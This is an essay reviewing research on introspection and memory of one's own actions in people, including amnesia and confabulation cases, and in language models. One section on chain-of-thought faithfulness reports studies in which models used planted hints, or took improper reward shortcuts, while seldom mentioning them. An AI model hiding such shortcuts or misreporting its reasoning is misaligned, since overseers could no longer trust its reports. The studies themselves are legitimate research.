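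This reply is consistent with much of what Nisbett and Wilson found. A shopper who thinks aloud will mention the knit and the sheerness but not position, because she is not thinking about it. But the woman with the column of figures will say "133" and "162" as she reaches them, so if she makes a mistake, a listener can tell at which step.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection to how people have used the stocking study. It argues that sceptics look for the wrong thing, since position was a cause of the shoppers' decision process and not part of it, so the shoppers could have been right about everything that went through their minds. That may be a fair defence of introspection, but it does little to help someone correct a bias, because a shopper who knows her own deliberation perfectly will keep choosing the stockings on the right until someone tells her about the effect.

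### How people weigh options

Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people might do better if someone alerted them beforehand to watch their own thinking. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) gave people such instructions in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. People made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic nearby. Afterwards, people said how much weight they had given each attribute and which shortcuts they had used, such as basing a choice on one attribute alone.

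The researchers then worked out which weights and shortcuts best fitted each person's choices. The weights people reported correlated with the fitted ones at .80 and .86 on average in two studies of homes, and at .57 for films. The task was easier for about half of the people choosing homes, who had relied on a single attribute and only needed to say which. Excluding such people, the averages were still .75 and .82 for homes, and .52 for films. Between 35 and 47 percent of people also identified the exact combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with the 17 percent expected from guessing.

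The researchers then showed each person's choices to an observer, who estimated the weights and was paid more for being accurate. The people who had made the choices did better, with average correlations 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, so they were not just inferring the weights from their choices as anyone could. Observers of a similar background guessed no better than other observers. This suggests that the people who made the choices were not relying on private theories about themselves either, such as a Manhattan resident's belief that she cares less than most people about space.

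This result surprised many researchers. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes. Their mean guess was .44, and only three guessed as high as .80. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about how introspective people thought they were did not predict it. Feeling that you know your own reasons is therefore poor evidence that you do.

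These findings are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's. In the newer experiments, people had to think about attributes on a labelled list to make their choices. The influences Nisbett and Wilson studied, such as position and memorised word pairs, affect people without seeming like reasons. An experiment would need to include both kinds of influence in the same choices to measure how much less access people have to the second kind.

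It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from access to particular earlier decisions. A person who has always hated traffic could report a high weight for it without remembering any of the 100 choices. An observer of the same age from the same city would not know about that hatred. Nisbett and Wilson had already noted that knowing one's own habits can make a person more accurate than observers, even if the person has no access to the mental process.

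### Interpreting oneself as one interprets others

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has built a general theory of self-knowledge on findings like these. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, he argues that people have a single faculty for working out what anyone thinks, including themselves. This faculty has to interpret sensory evidence and never detects a belief or decision directly. In one's own case, the evidence includes inner speech and mental images as well as behaviour. On this theory, we know ourselves better than we know others only because we have more evidence.

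Carruthers's main example comes from experiments in which students write an essay against their own opinion, for instance in favour of higher tuition fees. Students who think they chose freely to write it afterwards report being more in favour of higher fees, while those who think they had little choice do not. Writing the essay freely makes people feel bad, and they use the first opportunity in the questionnaire to feel better. If the first question is about how important the issue is, they say it is unimportant and then report the same opinion of fees as before. Carruthers argues that people who could read their own beliefs directly would know that they were giving a false answer, which should make them feel worse.

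Such people may also lose track of what they used to think. In a 1970 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Bem and McConnell asked people who had written such an essay what their attitude had been a week earlier. Those whose reported attitude had shifted said it had been the same all along, while people in a control group remembered their earlier attitudes accurately. The people whose attitudes had shifted could not correct the shift from memory, because they remembered already holding their new opinion.

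Some philosophers think that people sometimes know their thoughts directly and sometimes know them by interpreting themselves. Carruthers objects that nobody has explained when each happens, and that people confabulate about quite ordinary thoughts they should have been paying attention to. A commentary published with his essay raises two problems for his own view. First, people may make mistakes about their own thoughts but still make fewer than they do about other people's. Second, if people know their beliefs only by interpreting their inner speech, it is hard to see how they learned that inner speech is a good guide to those beliefs.

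Morris's experiments do not settle whether Carruthers's theory is right. They are evidence that the person who made a choice does better than an observer, but Carruthers never claimed otherwise. The person choosing a home had inner speech, images and feelings to interpret, while the observer saw only the choices. Testing Carruthers's theory would require giving an observer all of the chooser's sensory evidence, which no one can do with people. This is closer to possible with language models, because one model can read everything another has written.

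### Asking language models about their weights

Recent work on self-knowledge in language models started with *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024), which trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the output. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models did, even when the others had trained on the same facts about it. But a model could make these predictions by computing its answer and reading off the second character, which doesn't require knowing why it would give that answer.

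Plunkett and colleagues used the random weights they trained into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to study how the models explain their choices. The design resembles co-author Adam Morris's work with people. Each set of weights belonged to one of 100 imaginary characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. The weights behind the models' new choices correlated with the intended weights at .84 and .87, so the training had worked.

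The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from .54 to .74 for GPT-4o and from .50 to .75 for GPT-4o-mini. It also rose for new characters for whom the models had no instilled weights, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. So the training did more than teach the models particular answers, although they were still reporting weights.

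Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models were introspecting. The first round of training might have created two separate habits, choosing low ceilings for Macbeth and saying that Macbeth likes low ceilings, without introspection linking them. If so, the reports would be accurate only until one habit changed without the other. One could test this by changing a model's choices by some means other than training and checking whether its reports changed to match.

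### Knowledge of grammar

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested something that every language model has, the probabilities it gives to sentences. They took pairs of sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ that differed in one respect that made one of them ungrammatical. A model's preference between them is

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

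They also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should follow them.

These experiments also needed an observer. Models trained on different data assign different probabilities, so a model's answers may match its own probabilities best simply because no other model is similar enough to it. Song and colleagues thought that Binder's experiments had not ruled this out. They compared 21 open models, from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. A model would show evidence of introspection if its answers matched its own probabilities more closely than the similarity between models could explain.

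The first experiment showed no such advantage. The models did well on grammar by either method, so they had understood the question. But on the pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between their answers and their own probabilities never exceeded .25. A second experiment, on which of two words was more likely to come next, gave the same result, even with nonsense sentences that have no right answer.

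Comparing a model with a near-twin is a very demanding test of self-knowledge, because if their probabilities are almost the same, self-knowledge can give the model little measurable advantage. But the low correlations are a problem even without this comparison, because they mean that the models' answers were poor reports of their own probabilities. Song and colleagues did not train any model for the task, and they note that larger, closed models might do better.

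### Predicting one's own answers

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports more positive results from a set of tests called Introspect-Bench. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. In one test, they predicted a particular word of their own response. In another, they predicted which side of an ethical dilemma they would take if they reasoned about it at length. In a third, they saw one of their own responses and picked the question that had produced it from five similar ones. In the last, they wrote ten clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of the same model to guess.

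On average, models did better at these tasks when the tasks were about themselves than when they were about another model, a difference with about a 2 percent probability of arising by chance. The advantage may be small, since self-prediction scores average 64.2 percent and five of the ten models listed averaged higher than that overall. The clue test provides little evidence either way, because every model scored above 90 percent.

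The comparison also lacks Song's control for similarity. The researchers chose questions on which different models give different answers, so that common knowledge would not help. This choice also makes it harder for one model to stand in for another, and a model that simply worked out its own answer would do better than another model.

The ethical dilemmas are more interesting because the model had to predict a choice that differed from its first reaction. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to what it chose after long reasoning than its immediate answers were. The predictions could reflect knowledge of how it tends to reason. But when the researchers looked inside another model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking it for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma. They suggest that this leads to a more careful analysis. If so, the predictions may have been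 closer because the model analyzed the dilemma more carefully, without drawing on any knowledge of itself.

### Is a chain of thought a faithful account of causes?

A chain of thought resembles the thinking aloud that Ericsson and Simon recommended, because the model writes it before giving the answer. The usual test is much like Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, because researchers plant hints and look at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer.

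In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time. DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. They also trained models in settings where an improper shortcut earned full marks. The models learned to take the shortcut more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time. These models date from early 2025, and the results may differ for later ones.

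So a chain of thought can be part of what caused an answer without being a complete account of the causes. In the experiments on Claude's J-space, a model that had lost much of its internal working space did far better at maths if it wrote out its steps, which means it was using them. On a long calculation, the model probably worked from the totals it wrote down. The chain of thought tends to leave out influences like the hint, which can change the answer without being needed as a step.

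Plunkett and colleagues point out that these tests measure what models mention unprompted, not what they could report if asked. Almost none of Nisbett and Wilson's students mentioned the word pairs unprompted. About a third did when asked, though many of them may have been guessing.

### People and models against an informed observer

Nisbett and Wilson's proposed measure, accuracy above that of an observer, can be applied to both people and models. The figures below are correlations with the true value, except in the last row.

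| Who reported what | Own accuracy | Observer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, on what affected their judgment of an applicant's intelligence | .94 | .98 |
| People, on what affected three other judgments of her | −.31, .14, .11 | About the same |
| People, on their weights for homes | .80 | About .63 |
| People, on their weights for films | .57 | About .32 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on instilled weights, after training to report | .74, .75 | Not tested |
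| 21 open models, on their own sentence probabilities | .25 at most | No worse, for similar models |
| Models in Introspect-Bench, on their own outputs | Better than other models | Lower on average |

People have a clear advantage in one kind of task, where they were attending to the things they later reported. The evidence that models have an advantage is weaker. Plunkett and colleagues note that their trained models come close to the best human figure of about .80, but this accuracy doesn't establish an advantage. They compared the trained models with untrained versions of the same models, which had never seen the choices. An informed observer, such as another model that had read a few dozen of Macbeth's decisions about condos, might estimate his weights just as well.

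This measure is also limited because, in the studies of weights, the "true" weights are themselves estimates that a statistician made from the choices. An agent's reports count as right only when they agree with them, so the reports can never be shown to be more accurate than the estimates. Morris and colleagues showed that people know their own weights better than another person can tell by looking through the same 100 choices. That is still privileged access in the sense of knowing something with less effort, since the person who made the choices needed no statistics to say that she had cared mostly about the traffic.

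## Experiments on remembering and correcting one's own recent actions

A person can know that she cares mostly about traffic and still forget which homes she chose. In the choice blindness experiments, someone else gave people a false record of their choice, and they accepted it. In *I would not have done that* (2026), Sawa, Cremer and colleagues ran three experiments, with 500 participants in total, to study how well people remember their decisions after a few minutes when nobody gives them a false record.

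### Wrong guesses that went missing

The first experiment was a guessing game on a grid of 36 squares. The 300 players tried to uncover all the black squares and lost a point for every white square they touched. They knew the black squares lay in groups of two to four, and they could see one square from each group at the start. After four rounds, the researchers announced a bonus round. They showed the players where the black squares in round 1 had been and asked them to repeat their guesses from that round in the same order, including mistakes. Players earned $2 for succeeding, or $1 for coming close.

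Players touched an average of 13.8 white squares in round 1 but only 8.6 in the bonus round, which came a median of two minutes and 13 seconds after round 1 ended. Players might have left out mistakes to finish sooner, so before the bonus round the researchers asked another 49 people to estimate how many white squares they had touched in round 1. Their average estimate was 7.3, while the true average was 12.5.

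Many players knew they had left something out. Afterwards, 60 percent said they had touched fewer white squares in the bonus round than in round 1. But those who thought they had touched exactly as many had actually touched about five fewer.

For half the players, the boards in rounds 2 to 4 were symmetrical, and these players learned to use the symmetry. The two groups later recalled about the same number of wrong guesses from round 1 (8.3 and 8.9). The researchers had expected the players who learned the symmetry to recall fewer, because they might remember round 1 as though they had known about it all along.

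A good round in this game takes fewer guesses than a bad one, so anyone who forgets some guesses will seem to have played better. The second experiment avoided this problem. One hundred people each saw 60 sets of three boxes and chose one box from each set. Each box was labelled with a random noun and the number of items inside, from one to five. One box held gems, worth a point each, and the other two held worthless stones. After each choice, people saw what all three boxes contained. They then went through the same 60 sets again and earned points for repeating their earlier choices.

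People repeated 66 percent of their choices, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. They repeated 70 percent of the choices that had won gems and 63 percent of those that had not.

The game also had a hidden rule that one of the three positions never held gems. People gradually learned to avoid it, although only 22 percent mentioned a pattern when asked at the end. When they repeated their choices, they avoided this position from the first few sets on, as if they had known the rule before they could have learned it.

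Someone who has forgotten a choice might deliberately guess the box that won. To test this, the researchers told the 100 people in the third experiment about the rule before they repeated their choices, and marked the winning boxes in green. Deliberate guessing should then have increased the advantage for winning choices, but it stayed about the same, at 69 percent against 62. People also now reproduced some of their early choices of the empty position. Sawa and colleagues suggest that people could partly discount what they had learned once they saw it marked on the screen. The evidence for this is mixed, because people still chose the empty position slightly less often than they had the first time (26 percent against 28). This drop was about as large as in the second experiment, but it was not statistically reliable.

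People in the third experiment also rated their confidence in each answer. Their ratings averaged 61 when they remembered correctly and 47 when they did not, so they had some idea of when to trust their memory. But among the choices they remembered correctly, they were more confident about those that had won gems (64) than about those that had not (59). A person who relied on her confidence would be too quick to doubt accurate memories of her own mistakes.

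### What people did, would have done and would do now

The 66 percent figure does not show how much people remembered, because someone who always takes the box with the highest number could repeat nearly every choice without remembering any. *Remembering what you did* (Mazor, Seghezzi and Manohar, 2026) gives this as one reason psychologists have rarely studied memory for one's own decisions. It cites a review of 617 studies of memory for events, none of which measured whether people could remember what they had done or decided. Researchers who study memory for actions usually tell people which actions to perform, so that participants can't work out the answers from their own habits.

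Sawa and colleagues instead examined the mistakes people made when repeating their choices. In one analysis, they looked at cases where someone had chosen the gems but later picked one of the other two boxes, one of which was in the position that never held gems. Someone guessing at random would have picked that box half the time, but people picked it 40 percent of the time in the second experiment and 38 percent in the third. In a separate analysis of all forgotten choices, people picked the higher-numbered of the two remaining boxes about 65 percent of the time. Higher numbers were a sensible choice because stones carried no penalty.

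Sawa and colleagues conclude that people combine what they remember deciding with what they think they would have decided and what they would decide now. The last two are hard to separate, because someone who would avoid the left-hand box now will probably also think she would have avoided it then. The third experiment helps a little, because anyone who simply decided again would have taken the green box. The people in this analysis chose a different box and still tended to avoid the empty position, so they were presumably working out which wrong box they would have chosen.

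People can recover a recent decision by making it again, since the way they decide usually changes slowly. This is convenient because they don't have to keep track of what they knew at each moment. But it fails if they have since learned something relevant, as anyone who has just discovered a mistake has.

### A self-model and a set of lost keys

Mazor and colleagues propose that people remember their actions by combining a memory trace with a self-model, a simplified picture of how they tend to act. Their main example is a person looking for her keys. She vaguely remembers seeing them in the bedroom, but she knows that she rarely leaves them there. In the language of probability, she weighs how well the trace fits each place against how likely she was to leave the keys there:

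$$P(\text{place}\mid\text{trace}) \propto P(\text{trace}\mid\text{place})\times P(\text{place}\mid\text{self-model})$$

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100 percent. With some invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Place | How often she leaves the keys there | Chance of the vague memory if they are there | Probability that they are there |
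|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Office | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Entrance | 18% | 10% | 14% |
| Bedroom | 5% | 60% | 24% |
| Coat | 2% | 10% | 2% |

In the example, her memory suggests the bedroom, but she should look in the kitchen first. The keys turn up in her coat, and she changes her self-model to allow for this. The next day she clearly remembers leaving them by the entrance, and this time the memory outweighs her habits. If such a memory is 90 times as likely when the keys are there as when they are not, it raises the probability that they are by the entrance from 18 percent to 95 percent.

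On this account, when a trace is weak, people remember something they would typically have done. (Mazor and colleagues think that many patients who confabulate do this with hardly any usable trace.) This is usually efficient, and it can help people learn about the world. A cyclist who remembers riding home through the city, and knows that she takes the river path unless it is flooded, can infer that the path was flooded. But a self-model also tends to make people remember the correct action in place of a slip.

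The self-model also depends on the memories it helps to produce. Mazor and colleagues describe experiments in which people divided money between themselves and a partner. They later overestimated how much they had given away, even when paid for accuracy, because they had selectively forgotten their selfish decisions. Someone who thinks she is generous will therefore remember being generous and take this as further evidence that she is.

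*Don't make the same mistake twice* (Loehr, 2018) cites evidence that adults correct errors more easily when they remember making them. But Sawa and colleagues point out that forgetting errors could also help, since going over the decisions one should have made may train better habits.

### Correcting a slip within a fifth of a second

People can correct some mistakes before they have had time to forget them. In the 1960s the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt gave people tasks in which they had to answer each signal as fast as possible with one of four or ten responses. They could correct most of their errors without being told about them. Rabbitt (1966) found that these corrections were 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than ordinary correct responses.

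*Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020) gives figures from a later experiment in which people took 382 milliseconds on average to respond correctly to a signal, but only 179 to correct an error. Muscles become active at least 70 milliseconds before a finger presses a button, so the correction must have started about 110 milliseconds after the error. This is too fast for people to have been reacting to the sight of their own hands, so they had an internal source of information about the error. They could use it sooner than an onlooker could have reacted, which is a modest form of privileged access.

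In the early 1990s, two research groups found a brain signal that accompanies such errors. Electrodes on the scalp record a negative voltage, called the error negativity or error-related negativity, that starts at about the time of the wrong response and peaks within a tenth of a second. It starts before the finger has finished pressing the button, so the brain has apparently registered by then that something is wrong. Vidal and colleagues also describe partial errors, in which the muscle of the wrong thumb twitches but the person stops in time and presses with the right one.

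Rabbitt compared a quick decision to a committee vote called too early. Yeung and Summerfield (2012) explain in *Metacognition in human decision-making* that the remaining votes keep coming in after the person responds and may reveal that the response was wrong. This fits the finding that people detect fewer of their errors if the signal appears only briefly or if the next one follows quickly. In a related experiment, people moved a handle towards one of two targets to show which way a cloud of dots was moving. The dots disappeared as soon as the handle moved, yet people sometimes changed direction on the way, more often from wrong to right than the reverse. They were using information that had already reached them when they made their first decision.

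These corrections come from continuing to work on the problem, so people can make them without knowing they made a mistake. In an eye-movement experiment described in *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task*, 14 people had to look away from a target when it appeared. They looked the wrong way 27.5 percent of the time and noticed about half of these errors. They immediately corrected 93 percent of the errors they didn't notice, compared with 64 percent of those they noticed. This may be because quickly corrected errors are easier to miss.

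Awareness of an error seems to depend on a separate, slightly later process. A second brain signal, 200 to 400 milliseconds after the error, is larger when people say they noticed the error, according to *Early correlates of error-related brain activity predict subjective timing of error awareness*. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, found that people can notice an error even when the early signal is missing. *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness* used an inference task and found that one change to the task altered how many errors people noticed but not their accuracy, while another did the reverse, so people's awareness of their errors is a poor guide to how many they make.

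People usually respond more slowly on the trial after an error. Vidal and colleagues argue that caution is only part of the explanation. At first the error distracts people, and if the next signal comes too soon, they are more likely to get it wrong as well. If they have more time, they become more cautious and tend to make fewer errors. This differs from self-conditioning in language models because the harm comes from a brief distraction and fades without anyone deleting a record of the error.

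Detecting an error at once helps only if the person can still do something about it. Vidal and colleagues describe a 1985 rail accident at Flaujac, France, in which a traffic controller sent a train onto a single-track line while another was coming the other way. He realised his mistake almost immediately but had no way to contact the driver, and 35 people died.

### Losing one's place after a few seconds

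The formal models predicted that an agent without a record of its steps would repeat or skip some, however good it was at each one. Even interruptions of a few seconds have this effect on people. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014), 300 students went through a cycle of seven steps in the order of the letters in UNRAVEL. At each step, they saw a letter and a digit and answered a question about them. At U they said whether one of the characters was underlined or in italics, at N whether the letter was near the start of the alphabet, and at R whether one of the characters was red or yellow. Each step had its own pair of answer keys, so every key press showed which step the student thought she was on.

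About every six steps, the students had to type a few characters into a box and then pick up where they had left off. Some groups typed four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average, and another group typed two, which took 2.8 seconds. Immediately after the longer interruption, students did the wrong step 5.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent on later steps. For the shorter interruption, the figures were 4.3 and 2.0 percent. The interruptions did not make students worse at answering the questions.

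The shorter interruption took no longer than an ordinary step, so the memory of the last step can't simply have faded with time. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to one step keeps the next one ready in memory, and that interruptions prevent this by drawing attention elsewhere. After the longer interruptions, students were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one, whereas on other steps they were more likely to skip.

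Students hesitated only slightly after the longer interruptions and not at all after the shorter ones, so they probably did not notice that they had lost their place. The researchers scored each step against the one before, so a student who went from U to R and continued correctly made only one error. But in a safety procedure, the skipped step would remain undone. If the error rates for the longer interruption held throughout a long procedure, the chance of having made no sequence errors would drop below half at step 39 with no interruptions, and at about step 30 with an interruption before every sixth step.

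Interruptions do not harm every kind of thinking in this way. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports no overall harm to people's choices when they were interrupted while weighing options. They seemed to remember some of what they had learned before the interruption and to use it afterwards. People can often still decide well after forgetting a few facts, whereas being even one step off in a sequence is already an error.

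Altmann and colleagues note that in many earlier studies of interruptions, people took longer to resume but did not make more errors. The displays in many of those studies showed more information, which people may have used to work out where they had been. The students in the UNRAVEL experiment had a sheet with the rules beside them, but nothing to show which step they had done last. A simple mark next to each completed step would probably have prevented most of these errors.

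### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

People may be less likely to find fault with an earlier thought if they know it was their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* with a version of the choice blindness trick. In their first experiment, 237 people solved five logic problems, choosing one of five answers to each and writing an argument for it. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument from someone else, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers falsely told people that they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and argument as another person's.

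About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed something. Of the others, 56 percent rejected their own argument, and 58 percent did so in a second experiment with 174 people. They rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often than those for right ones, by 66 to 41 percent in the first experiment and 69 to 43 percent in the second.

The second experiment also tested whether writing an argument improved people's answers. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem before justifying it. On the problem the researchers later used for the trick, people changed 17 percent of their wrong answers and 13 percent of their right ones while writing, which is not a reliable difference. They were much better at telling good answers from bad when they thought someone else had written the argument.

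The share of right answers rose from 41 to 62 percent in the first experiment and from 43 to 64 percent in the second. Part of this improvement arose because one of the two answers people saw was always right, so they would have scored 50 percent by choosing at random. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* also questions the result because the analysis left out everyone who noticed the trick, and these people tended to have done better on the problems. Those who remained may simply have been paying less attention, both to the problems and to their own answers.

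The trick also changed two things at once, because people saw their own argument under a stranger's name and thought they disagreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues note that people examine arguments more carefully when they disagree with the conclusion, regardless of who wrote them. Testing whether authorship itself matters would require showing people their own arguments as a stranger's without changing what they believed their answer had been.

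Even so, the people in this experiment did better because they were wrong about which answer they had given. A correct record of their answers might have led many of them to keep a mistake. Hugo Mercier, one of the researchers, and Dan Sperber have argued that people reason best in discussion, where it makes sense to start with a weak argument and let the other person find its faults. Someone working alone may get some of the same benefit by rereading her work as if a stranger had written it.

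### How far short tasks apply to long reasoning

In these experiments, researchers can change one thing and see which kind of mistake it affects. For example, Altmann and colleagues showed that interruptions cause mistakes in the order of steps but not in how people perform each step. These two kinds of mistake would be much harder to separate in a day's work on a legal brief.

But the quick self-correction that Rabbitt studied may not extend to harder problems. Yeung and Summerfield point out that errors in tasks like his come from haste, so people usually know the right answer a moment later. In tasks that stay difficult however long one looks, people are sometimes unsure of an answer but rarely certain that it is wrong. A woman who writes 7 when she means to write 8 will probably notice at once, but if she believes that seven eights are 54, another fifth of a second of thought will not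 correct her. Yeung and Summerfield also doubt that findings from simple, separate decisions will apply to actions that take longer and serve changing goals.

Mistakes also had little chance to build up in most of these tasks. Misremembering one box did not change the contents of the next, and each UNRAVEL question came with new letters and digits. The experiments therefore estimate how often people forget, lose their place or accept a bad argument on a single occasion. In a long calculation, one forgotten error can affect everything after it.

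A more direct test would give people a hundred-step calculation and let only some of them look back at their working. The experimenter could also secretly correct or add mistakes in other participants' working. But the people who could not look back would still remember some of what they had done, so the test would not show how an agent performs with no access to its earlier steps.

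## Case reports of people who lose track of their own recent past

Surgery and illnesses such as infections sometimes take away a person's memory of the last few minutes, something no experimenter can do to a healthy person. The people affected can usually still talk and reason, so doctors can see which mistakes they make.

### Dense amnesia

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, an American with severe epilepsy known to researchers as H.M. Scoville removed much of the hippocampus, which people need to form lasting memories of events, from both sides of Molaison's brain. H.M. had fewer seizures afterwards but could no longer remember anything new that happened to him. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, he could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds.

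Within that time he thought well. He understood complicated sentences and got jokes that relied on a double meaning. He could also learn skills, such as tracing a star seen only in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised. But when he traced a route through a maze by touch, practice made him faster without reducing his wrong turns, because avoiding them required remembering which turns had been wrong. The usual explanation is that the operation spared the parts of the brain that hold current thoughts and learn skills but removed the parts that store single events.

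Clive Wearing, an English musician, lost his memory to a brain infection in 1985. *The Abyss* (Sacks, 2007) describes his memory span as only seconds. Wearing could still work out how many orders eight bells can ring in, and immediately answered forty thousand (the exact number is 40,320). He could walk to the dining room alone, but he got lost if he stopped on the way to think.

He could also play and conduct whole pieces of music. His wife Deborah thought that the rhythm, key and melody of each phrase showed him where he was in the piece. Music gave him a cue to the next step that did not depend on memory, and the students in the UNRAVEL experiment had no such cue. His playing and conducting support James's guess that a mind aware only of the present moment could still behave sensibly if something else supplied the order.

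### The diary Wearing did not believe

Wearing kept a diary, but it did not help him. Every few minutes he felt that he had just become conscious for the first time, and he wrote this down with the time. Then he saw that he had written the same thing in the previous entry, and he crossed that entry out. Deborah Wearing told Radiolab (2010) that one entry read "Truly awake first time. Ignore the last entry."

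His reasoning makes sense if we assume that he would remember having been awake. He did not remember it, so he concluded that the earlier entry was wrong. The assumption was false, but he could not learn this from experience because he forgot each time it misled him. Sacks points out that other people with amnesia draw sensible conclusions from an empty coffee cup or a diary in their own handwriting.

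It is unclear whether amnesia caused the patient's feeling of having just woken. *Dense amnesia in a professional musician following Herpes simplex virus encephalitis* (Wilson, Baddeley and Kapur, 1995) attributed the feeling to a delusion. A later report on the same patient, *Prominent and persistent loss of past awareness in amnesia* (2008), also considered impaired consciousness and a coping strategy as possible explanations.

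*Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) describes three more people with severe amnesia who repeatedly felt this way. One said it was as if he had just woken from a three-minute nap. All three had inflammation around the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. Servais and colleagues suggest that each moment of the patients' experience was no longer properly connected to the one before, and they named the condition after James's stream of consciousness. They add that most people with severe amnesia don't report this feeling, so memory loss alone may not be enough to cause it. If Wilson and colleagues are right, Wearing's rejection of his diary is better evidence about delusion than about amnesia.

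### Asking the same question again

Transient global amnesia begins suddenly and ends within a day. During an attack, people retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds, according to the *Guideline “Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)” of the German Society of Neurology*. They know who they are and can still cook or drive. *Forgetting the Unforgettable* adds that their language, calculation and abstract reasoning remain intact. Yet they repeatedly ask questions such as "How did I get here?"

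The patient finds himself somewhere without knowing why, so he asks, and someone tells him. He probably repeats the question because a minute or two later he has forgotten both the answer and that he asked. The second occasion seems just like the first, as the two exits do to the absent-minded driver, so he is likely to do the same thing again. Each question is reasonable given what he knows at the time, and the mistake is in the repetition, which he cannot see.

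Distress may also play a part, since patients seem troubled, and worried people with good memories repeat questions too. Patients may also have trouble stopping a response once they have started it. Moving a patient to a different setting could help distinguish this from memory loss alone. If he repeats questions only because he doesn't remember asking them, his questions should change with what he sees around him, but if he can't stop a response, they should stay the same.

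Doctors do not know what causes most attacks of transient global amnesia. *Transient Global Amnesia Associated with an Acute Infarction at the Cingulate Gyrus* lists proposed causes, including problems with blood supply, epilepsy, migraine and psychological disturbance.

### Old habits in place of missing memories

A 67-year-old woman told her doctor that her illness had begun with a sore throat, that she had been unable to go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor. She had Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder caused by a severe lack of vitamin B1. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, use her case to show that most confabulations sound like ordinary memories to anyone who doesn't know the patient. Fewer than 5 percent of those they and their colleagues recorded were bizarre. Most often,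 patients mistake something they used to do regularly for a particular recent event.

Mazor and colleagues describe B.E., a shopkeeper who had earned extra money by doing stocktakes for other shops. After an operation on a weakened artery in his brain, he repeatedly remembered recent stocktakes that had not happened, often in shops where he had never worked. No single real event matched these memories, so he was probably not just misdating older ones. Mazor and colleagues attribute the false memories to his self-model, and add that the corrupted memory trace in such patients still feels familiar. Patients with Alzheimer's disease may also fall back on habit, but they tend to present it as habit. If asked whether they read the newspaper this morning, they may answer that they always do.

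This account doesn't explain why B.E. confabulated about stocktakes and not about his other routines. Burgess and McNeil first reported his case in *Content-specific confabulation* (1999). They found that his false memories stayed within one small area of his life for twelve weeks, and they considered this a problem for the theories of the time.

Confabulation seems to require some working hippocampus. Dalla Barba and La Corte cite a review of 79 people who confabulated, none of whom had damage to the hippocampus, and report that people who have lost both hippocampi completely have amnesia without confabulation. Some patients with damage on both sides do confabulate, but Dalla Barba and La Corte argue that part of the hippocampus survived in these cases. If they are right, a damaged source of memories can produce more false beliefs about the past than a missing one. But complete destruction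 must be uncommon, so the evidence about it comes from few people.

Schnider (2003) argued against the older explanation that patients invent things to fill gaps in their memory. He found that confabulating patients were no more likely than other people with amnesia to answer questions about things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" He also argued against explanations based on poor planning and self-control, because these problems were just as common in patients with equally severe amnesia who did not confabulate.

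Schnider thinks patients who confabulate without prompting cannot suppress memories that are irrelevant to the present. To test this, he showed people a long series of pictures and asked them to point out any that came up twice. An hour later he showed the same pictures in a new order and asked only about repeats within this second series. Patients who confabulated without prompting had a larger increase in false alarms than any of the others. They recognised the pictures but could not tell whether they had seen them minutes or an hour ago. Filling gaps in memory may still explain some of the false answers that patients give only when questioned.

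These patients also act on their mistakes. One of Schnider's patients, a dentist, repeatedly left the hospital because he was convinced that people were waiting for him at his clinic. One false belief can also lead to another. *Stranger than Fiction* describes a man, Henry, who had been married for 30 years and had four children. He said he had been married for four months. When asked how he could already have four children, he said they were adopted. He kept his story consistent by replacing a true belief about his children with a false one. A patient in a transient attack asks how he got there, which gives other people a chance to correct him, but Henry and the dentist saw no reason to ask.

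### Checking without becoming sure

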